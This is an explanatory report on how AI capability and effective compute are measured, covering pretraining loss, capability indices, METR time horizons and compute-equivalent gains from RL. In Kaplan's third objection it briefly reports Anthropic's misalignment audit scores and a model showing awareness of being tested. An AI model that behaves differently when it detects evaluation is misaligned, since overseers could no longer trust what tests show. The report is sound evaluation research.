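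Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, accepts that loss and ability are correlated but asks how much of the correlation comes from everything in AI improving over time. Pachocki himself says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty matters less for effective compute than for forecasting abilities, because a measure has to rank models correctly, and it can do that even if nobody knows what a score of 0.70 means in practice.

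Pachocki concedes four limits of loss as a measure of ability. Developers test on different data and train on different mixtures, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Loss also leaves out progress made after pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Finally, nobody knows the floor on loss, which is the constant $E$ in the scaling law.

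The choice of test data matters a great deal because Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's internal codebase. He notes that, given what GPT-2 and GPT-3 were trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. An effective compute figure would have the same problem, because training on more code would raise it far more if it were measured on code than if it were measured on ordinary prose.

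### Tokenizers and the unknown floor

Loss per token depends on what counts as a token. Take a passage of 1,000 bytes, where a byte is roughly one character of English. One tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts the passage into 250 tokens, and another cuts it into 200. Two models assign the whole passage the same probability, for a total loss of 225. The first model's loss is 0.90 per token and the second's is 1.125, although neither predicts better than the other. Dividing by bytes removes the difference:

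$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models come out at 0.32 bits per byte.

OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer packs more code into each token, an equally good model would have a higher loss per token, so the nearly flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could understate the progress.

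Microsoft made its results comparable with OpenAI's by using OpenAI's test data, with permission, and the same tokenizer. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, which puts it close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case and said that wider comparisons might need bits per byte as well as different test sets. Bits per byte corrects only for the tokenizer, so results still can't be compared if one company tests on repetitive boilerplate and another on dense research code.

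The unknown floor is a particular problem for effective compute, because a scaling curve describes how the loss above the floor $E$ shrinks. Suppose that with the reference recipe this excess falls as compute to the power −0.1. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 then corresponds to multiplying the recipe's compute by

$$\left(\frac{0.91-E}{0.76-E}\right)^{10}$$

That is a factor of 6 if the floor is 0, 17 if it is 0.3, and about 750 if it is 0.6. In practice, researchers would fit the floor and the exponent together to the reference recipe's runs. This would bring the figures closer together within the range those runs cover, but they would spread apart again beyond it, where a frontier model usually falls.

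### How an index puts models and benchmarks on one scale

A capability index measures what a model can do on tests. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index of this kind. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

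$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. A computer adjusts all three sets of values together until the predicted probabilities fit the actual results as well as possible. An overall index can treat each benchmark as a single question and use a model's score on it in place of the probability of a correct answer.

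Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and another 150, both with a discrimination of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 12% on the harder one. If a later model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 27%, its ability is about 140, and researchers can compare it with the first model even though it never took the easier benchmark. When models saturate the easier benchmarks, researchers can therefore extend the index by adding harder ones, using the models that took both to place them on the same scale.

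The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able. A ten-point gain may also take different amounts of compute at different levels, so points need to be converted before they can be used in an effective compute figure. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, explains that Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which combines internal and external benchmarks.

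An index covers only the abilities that its benchmarks test. Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration since 2023 and found strong evidence in three: the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, which suit RL with verifiable rewards. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. These results suggest that an index may overstate how much RL improves general ability.

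Indices also give imprecise scores to models that have only learned to predict text. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives Chinchilla, the model from Hoffmann's 2022 work on scaling laws, a score of 111 with an interval from 90 to 116. The reasoning model o3 scores 147, with an interval from 144 to 149. A reference recipe that uses only pretraining may therefore fall on the least certain part of the scale. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version of the index with better-justified intervals, though they are not necessarily narrower.

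### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most important one for effective compute is that loss does not depend on RL. Kaplan supported this with loss figures and AECI scores for both companies' models, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The table sets them beside Epoch AI's index. ("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the informal name of the October 2024 update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

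| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 (anchor) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1–143.5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9–130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9–148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4–139.3) |

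On the AECI, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for using loss as the measure, because its loss is clearly lower than o3's but it scores 12 points lower. Loss therefore implies that GPT-4.5 has more effective compute than o3, while the index implies the opposite. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's index also ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, with intervals that don't overlap, so the ranking doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

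Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that only the shapes of their curves are therefore comparable. Claude's 0.279 is therefore not evidence that it predicts better than GPT-4o. The AECI scores also come from unequal tests, because Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. For both measures, comparisons between models from the same company are safer.

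Even those don't isolate RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which seems right, but o3 also uses far more inference compute on each answer. The 22 points come from everything that changed apart from the base model's loss, including fine-tuning data and longer reasoning.

Kaplan's examples also come from a period when pretraining loss was barely changing. In 2026 loss and ability improved together at Anthropic. Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an AECI score of 169.9, its successor Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. There are still small reversals. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). Loss seems to be a decent guide to ability when developers are improving pretraining,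 and a bad one when they are mainly improving something else.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. If a limit applied to loss, they could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining or by adding other objectives. This would do almost no commercial harm, because customers don't choose models by their loss. To look worse on an index, a developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results. But a developer can inflate its score on an index by training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

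The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits, misalignment scores fell as base models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. He adds that developers could move next-token prediction into the RL stage. A loss measured at the end of pretraining would then leave out some of the next-token prediction as well as the RL.

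Pachocki and Kaplan disagree more about policy than about measurement. Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not capture chain-of-thought reasoning, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside indices and other tests.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in human working time. It gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares the model's success rate with how long each task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how the original version of this measure put three benchmarks on a common scale. Their tasks ranged from single steps that take a person a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

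METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. This is the same formula as in the index, except that human time supplies the difficulty. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, METR also reads an 80% horizon off the same curve. If $\beta$ is 1 and the 50% horizon is an hour, the 80% horizon is only 15 minutes.

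The unit is easier to interpret than an index point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4 and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their horizons differ by a factor of ten.

The measure becomes very uncertain at the top of the range. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few tasks to show where its limit was. The month before, METR had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

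Horizons are also shorter on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. A 50% horizon on this work would be at most a few hours, even though METR's central estimate for a model from February was already 12 hours. The models and tasks differ, so the gap isn't a clean measurement, but it supports Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people overestimate AI's real-world abilities when they extrapolate from benchmark horizons. A METR study, summarised in its *Notes*, similarly found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

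The three measures would give very different results for model M. Suppose M has a loss of 0.90 after pretraining. With careful prompting, the base model scores 122 on an index, and its score rises to 126 after imitation and 140 after RL. Its time horizon rises from 1 minute to 4 minutes after imitation and 30 minutes after RL. Measured by loss, M gained nothing from imitation or RL. It gained 18 points on the index, though some of the 4 points from imitation may only mean that M now answers in the format the tests require. Its time horizon grew 30-fold, but the starting figure is nearly meaningless because a base model can't reliably follow instructions or operate tools.

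An index of benchmark scores is the most workable measure for all three kinds of training, because any of them can raise it and a base model can at least attempt many of its benchmarks. The index should be reported with a list of those benchmarks and the base model's loss where known, since loss measures the effect of pretraining much more finely.

### Why loss and the indices disagree about the pace

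The choice of measure also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. In an analysis of 24 November 2026, which 机器之心 reported, METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since the start of 2026 than before, while growth in the ECI had not sped up as much. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for loss. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in early 2022 to about 0.90 in late 2025, or 0.024 a year. By November 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732, so loss fell in 2026 at a rate of about 0.18 a year, seven or eight times as fast.

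Much of the mismatch may come from how slowly loss had been improving. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4, from March 2023, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Any revival in pretraining would therefore look like a large multiple of the earlier pace. The index, however, had been rising the whole time because of RL. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Both curves can be right if OpenAI improved different parts of training at different times.

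Toby Ord, who made the argument about RL's low information content, worries that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI's held-out data is small. *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (Hindustan Times) describes that data as a fixed snapshot of company code. A small sample of one company's code could easily be unrepresentative, and newer models might predict it better for reasons that don't carry over to other text.

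Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, on different data, which is some evidence that OpenAI's speed-up is not purely an artefact. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at a rate of about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. This speed-up of roughly two and a half times is much smaller than OpenAI's, so something particular to OpenAI's data or its slow baseline could still account for part of the difference.

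The floor does not explain the mismatch. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as loss approaches the floor. If that were already happening, the index should have sped up more than loss did, but METR found the opposite. However, the benchmarks in the index may miss the new abilities, such as solving open mathematics problems.

METR also spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was confident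 that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to AI now helping to develop AI. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Outsiders can't properly check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

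*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a different explanation. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The slope of Anthropic's trend increased by a similar amount, but only in late 2025. The post suggests that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale RL as OpenAI, just later, and that AI assistance need not have contributed much to the increase.

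This fits the index scores well but doesn't explain Anthropic's loss curve. RL doesn't change the base model's loss, and Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.225 in November 2026, so pretraining must have improved too. That doesn't show that AI assistance was responsible. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's faster improvement in loss to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

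## How is a gain from fine-tuning or RL converted into pretraining compute?

Fine-tuning and RL can raise a model's score a lot while adding little to its training compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) measures such an improvement in effective compute. If RL has a CEG of 5 on some benchmark, the model would have needed five times its pretraining compute to score as well without RL.

### From points to a multiple

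The calculation begins with a reference curve. Researchers test models that one recipe produced at several sizes, and fit a curve of score against compute. Over a limited range, scores often rise by a similar number of points each time compute grows tenfold, which gives the simplest curve:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(C) = a + b\log_{10} C$$

The slope $b$ is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The researchers then test the model before and after RL, with the same questions and instructions, and get the scores $s_0$ and $s_1$. If the model used compute $C$ and lies on the curve before RL, the reference recipe would reach $s_1$ with some larger compute $C'$. Subtracting one point on the curve from the other gives $s_1 - s_0 = b\log_{10}(C'/C)$, so

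$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{(s_1-s_0)/b}$$

Model M used $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in pretraining. Suppose its developer followed the reference recipe and gave the reference models the same brief fine-tuning as M, so that none would lose points for not following the test's instructions. On an index from 0 to 100 (not the scale on which M scored 122 earlier), RL raises M from 60 to 75, and the reference curve rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The CEG is therefore $10^{15/10}$, or about 32, and M's effective compute rises from $6 \times 10^{24}$ to about $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

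Hardly any of this gain comes from the extra operations. M's RL stage added 8.5% to its training compute, and the same amount of extra pretraining would have raised the index by only about a third of a point. Dividing M's effective compute by all the operations in its training, including RL, gives a factor of 29 instead of 32.

On a second benchmark, the same RL run raises M's score by only 2 points, and the reference curve rises 5 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The CEG there is $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, and M's effective compute is $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The better way to get a single figure is to average the exponents, which gives a CEG of about 9. A plain average of 32 and 2.5 gives 17, and with more benchmarks one very large CEG would dominate the plain average.

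Both the gain and the slope come from noisy data. If their errors are independent, the standard error of $\log_{10}\text{CEG}$ is roughly

$$\frac{\Delta s}{b}\sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_{\Delta s}}{\Delta s}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_b}{b}\right)^2}$$

where $\Delta s$ is the gain $s_1 - s_0$ and each $\sigma$ is a standard error. If M gained 15 points, give or take 2, and the slope is 10, give or take 2, the 95% interval for the CEG runs from about 6 to 160. Most of that width comes from the slope, which in practice often rests on a handful of models.

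The shape of the curve matters as well. A straight line can't hold everywhere, because no score exceeds 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The exponent then depends on the change in the odds of a correct answer:

$$\log_{10}\text{CEG} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{s_1}{1-s_1}-\ln\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\right]$$

Here the scores are fractions and $k$ sets the steepness. If the sigmoid has the same slope at 60% as the straight line, M's CEG is 46 instead of 32. The two curves differ much more near the top of the scale, where a rise from 90% to 95% has a CEG of about 3 on the line and 62 on the sigmoid.

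### The first estimates for post-training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic attempt to put post-training methods on this scale. They used published results, without running new experiments, to work out how much extra pretraining compute would give the same improvement as each of fourteen techniques, including tool use, better prompts and fine-tuning on selected data.

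Few of the original papers had tested enough model sizes to fit a curve, so Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for cases where an improved small model beat a larger model without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual, mathematical and date-related questions. GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so the CEG on those questions is at least 20. Toolformer gained almost nothing in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, so the CEG there is 1.

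Most of the techniques had a CEG above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute. Four of the cases show the CEG from different kinds of further training.

| Model | Further training | CEG | Compute, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Imitation of people using a web browser | About 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% |
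| Orca | Imitation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5%, without the teachers |
| InstructGPT | Imitation, then RL from human feedback | Over 3,900 on human preference, over 130 on three language benchmarks, none on many others | 0.31% |
| Minerva | Prediction of carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier science and maths tests, over 67 on harder maths | 10% |

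The 3,900-fold gain for InstructGPT is the least trustworthy figure here. It is based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is what the RL stage trained the model to improve. It is also the product of two factors, over 30 for imitation and over 130 for RL. The largest model in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, and nobody observed a 3,900-fold gap. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several techniques yields less than the product of their separate gains.

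The reference models can distort the result as much as the benchmark can. Chain-of-thought prompting had a CEG of about 9 on several tests when the reference models were Google's PaLM family. With a later family from Anthropic, Davidson and colleagues got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The later tests involved less mathematics, which explains some of the drop. The largest PaLM model had also trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved it less than it should have. This flattened the reference curve, which makes any technique measured against it look better.

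Selective publication biases the figures in the same direction. Researchers who invent a technique are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models if it favors their technique, so the highest figures probably come from benchmarks on which larger models did badly anyway.

### What reasoning training was worth

The RL in InstructGPT taught the model to give answers people liked. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, used RL to improve its reasoning. To measure the gain from this RL, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated for Epoch AI in 2025 how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They assumed that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o.

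They used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has PhD-level multiple-choice science questions; MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a dataset of school mathematics competition problems; and OTIS Mock AIME, practice papers for a harder competition. They fitted a sigmoid to the pretraining compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models as the reference curve. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute a plain GPT model would need to reach o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

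On GPQA Diamond the CEG was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the estimate with o1-preview, with o1 at a lower reasoning effort, and with o3, though they thought o3 might well have come from the newer GPT-4.1. They also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they guessed was the same model before reasoning training. The Claude results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and the OpenAI results were broadly similar. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to these models' compute, so a gain of about 10 is very large relative to the compute added.

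The gain also varied across benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking budget had a CEG four times higher on Mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks, about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped very little on GeoBench, where a model guesses the location of a photograph, or on a test of creative fiction. A CEG for reasoning training measures the gain on tests with checkable answers rather than in general.

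Ho and Berg listed several reasons to distrust their numbers. They had few reference models, some benchmark questions may have leaked into training data, and the pairings of reasoning models with base models were guesses. They also fitted one curve to GPT models released over several years, while OpenAI was improving its pretraining methods. The curve therefore reflects better methods as well as more compute, which makes it steeper than the curve for any single recipe would be. This error makes the CEG too low, because less compute is needed to close a given gap on a steeper curve.

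### Beyond the end of the curve

M's effective compute of $1.9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is only as accurate as the reference curve at that point. If the largest reference run used $10^{25}$ FLOP, it scored about 62, and no reference run has reached M's 75. The observed runs would then show only that the CEG is above 1.7. The estimate of 32 would depend on the assumption that the line continues past $10^{25}$ FLOP.

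Extrapolation can produce implausible estimates of CEG, as it did for Minerva. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the plain models' scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and got a CEG of 1,700 for Minerva's fine-tuning. The estimate rose to 1.2 million when Minerva answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. They called some of these figures implausibly high and took them as a sign that the line was wrong. Comparing the models directly gave a much safer lower bound. A Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a plain PaLM with 540 billion, so the CEG was above 67. An estimate that relies on extrapolation should come with a bound like this one.

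The supply of text also limits the conversion. Epoch AI points out that the world doesn't currently have enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than the biggest of 2025. A CEG of 10,000 therefore describes a run that nobody could carry out with the same recipe. A developer could make up the shortfall with model-written text, but that would change the recipe and probably the scaling behaviour.

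Some gains have no equivalent in pretraining compute. If the reference recipe levels off at 20% on a test of computer use and RL brings M to 50%, the equation for $C'$ has no solution. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many of the programs that turn a language model into an agent, because a language model without such a program can't browse the web or run code, however long it is trained.

Close to this limit, the CEG is defined but means very little. If a benchmark score rises by 0.1 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a one-point gain has a CEG of ten billion. The CEG is that large because pretraining barely improves the score, and the technique itself may have done almost nothing. On one dataset in the later chain-of-thought comparison, the larger reference model scored worse than the smaller one, and the formula gave a CEG of 0.05 for a technique that clearly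 helped the larger model.

The most honest way to handle such cases is to report a lower bound, such as "more than 100 times the largest reference run". Another is to switch to a reference recipe that can do the task, for instance by comparing two agent designs, as Davidson and colleagues suggest. Switching recipes changes the measured gain enormously. Suppose doubling compute with a new method improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase did with the old one. Three doublings with the new method then count as a factor of a billion on the old scale and a factor of 8 on the new one.

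One can instead apply the improved method to smaller models, which avoids guessing how the old recipe would perform at sizes nobody has trained. If a model with a twentieth of M's pretraining compute reaches 60 after RL, the gain is 20-fold. But RL may appear worthless on small models, because they hardly ever succeed.

### Three times a year or sixty

The same choices explain why estimates of how fast AI methods improve differ. Ho and colleagues used pretraining loss and found a rate of about 3-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, found much higher rates using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.

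Scher took thirteen scores on the index, from 5 to 65. For each score, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through their compute over time, except at the highest score, which had too few models for a slope. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 57-fold a year by a weighted average of the slopes, and 16-fold by the median. The slopes varied widely. The yearly fall was 9-fold for a score of 20, 210-fold for 25 and 30,000-fold for 45.

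One critic took this spread as proof that the method was unreliable, and suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had produced the high average. Both had used a lot of compute for their ability, so later models would look efficient by comparison. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so they were not the main cause. The remaining spread is a good reason to prefer the median. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

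The rates of 3 and 60 differ mostly because they measure different things. The higher figure covers catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to match an earlier result. They can distil the leaders' models, and they may have trained for tests that older models weren't trained for. Loss on held-out text reflects very little of this. A forecaster who wants to know how fast the best models will improve therefore shouldn't use the 60 without adjustment.

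Scher and the critic also disagreed about reasoning models. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning effort and treated reasoning as one more improvement in method, like the transformer. The critic replied that training compute used to be a fair proxy for the resources an ability requires, but isn't for reasoning models, because they shift some of those resources from training to use. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B used an eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outscored it. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while the older model generated 8.5 million.

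### How much of the gain is longer reasoning?

Ho and Berg had the same worry about their own estimate, so they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with extended thinking on and off. Training and extended thinking each seemed to contribute about half. Because such gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold CEG means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the "training" half also came from longer reasoning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord used Epoch AI's data to correct for this. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths to estimate its score if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain at equal length, and the rest of the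 gain comes with the extra tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain with longer answers | Share that needs longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The Mock AIME figure comes partly from fitting a straight line to scores close to zero. Ord also tried sigmoids, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the rest of the gain.

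The calculation seems sound, but it doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained 28 points on MATH if someone had let it write 30 times as much. Ord himself says that RL taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. His percentages show how much of the improvement requires extra compute each time a user asks a question, not how much would have happened without RL.

To separate the effect of RL from the effect of a larger token budget, the developer also has to test the pre-RL model with the larger budget. That model can use the extra tokens, though less well, by answering each question many times and taking a majority vote. Suppose M writes 500 tokens per question before RL and 10,000 after it, and its developer tests both versions with both budgets.

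| | 500 tokens per question | 10,000 tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| M before RL | 60 | 65, by voting over 20 answers |
| M after RL | 64 | 75 |

With short answers, RL gains 4 points, for a CEG of 2.5. With long answers, it gains 10 points, for a CEG of 10 if the reference curve has the same slope at that length. The original figure of 32 compares the top left of the table with the bottom right, so it combines the effect of training with that of a 20-fold increase in inference compute. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The CEG of 10 is the best measure of what RL added for someone willing to use long answers. Any of the three should be published with the number of tokens used.

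Voting can also have a large effect. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs for each problem and then chose among them. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the number of candidates from a thousand to a million improved performance by as much as multiplying training compute by more than 100. A comparison that doesn't let the older model use voting or a similar method will overstate the gain from RL.

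Comparing models at the same inference compute requires choosing a unit. The newer Qwen model wrote seven times as many tokens as the older one, but it has only about 3 billion active parameters, compared with 72 billion. At two operations per active parameter per token, it used about 70% fewer operations to complete the index. The newer model would therefore fare better if the two were matched by operations than if they were matched by tokens. Operations are the more consistent unit for effective compute because training compute is already counted that way.

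When nobody can rerun the models, a rougher method is to estimate the tradeoff between training and inference compute across many models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training compute and compares the best scores in each group at different token counts. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group needed about 111,000 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, although the paper gives 1.4. At this rate, M's 20-fold longer answers would be equivalent to about 13 times its training compute, leaving a factor of 2.4 out of the 32 for RL.

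This correction is crude because the groups differ in much more than training compute. The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much per additional token as the smaller one, but on a test of tool use the smaller one gained more. In every group, scores eventually stopped rising, and after that point extra tokens could not substitute for more training.

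### When longer answers are just bigger jobs

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an early reasoning model, and later ones may have improved differently. Ord examined this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* using OpenAI's charts of performance against answer length. To reach the same performance, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, and GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. Each new model therefore performed better at a given answer length, but RL may not be the only reason, because OpenAI could have changed other parts of the training too.

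In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt disputed Ord's broader conclusion in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Models are using more tokens partly because they now take on longer tasks, which also take people more time. Greenblatt proposes measuring the cost of the model's work as a fraction of what a person would charge for it.

Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. A model that completes a one-hour task for $5 costs 5% of the human price. If its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times the inference compute but still costs 5% of the human price, so Greenblatt wouldn't count that as inference scaling. If the successor had spent the $50 on the one-hour task, its cost would have risen to 50% of the human price, and that kind of gain can't be repeated many times before people are cheaper. Ord similarly points out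 that if the tasks AI can complete get three times longer each year and their costs also triple, AI stays at the same price relative to people.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the cheap kind, with exceptions such as the results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a hypothesis, because the charts in the essay use invented data. It is hard to test with METR's published curves of success against spending, because they show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, and an agent that knew its budget was small might have worked differently.

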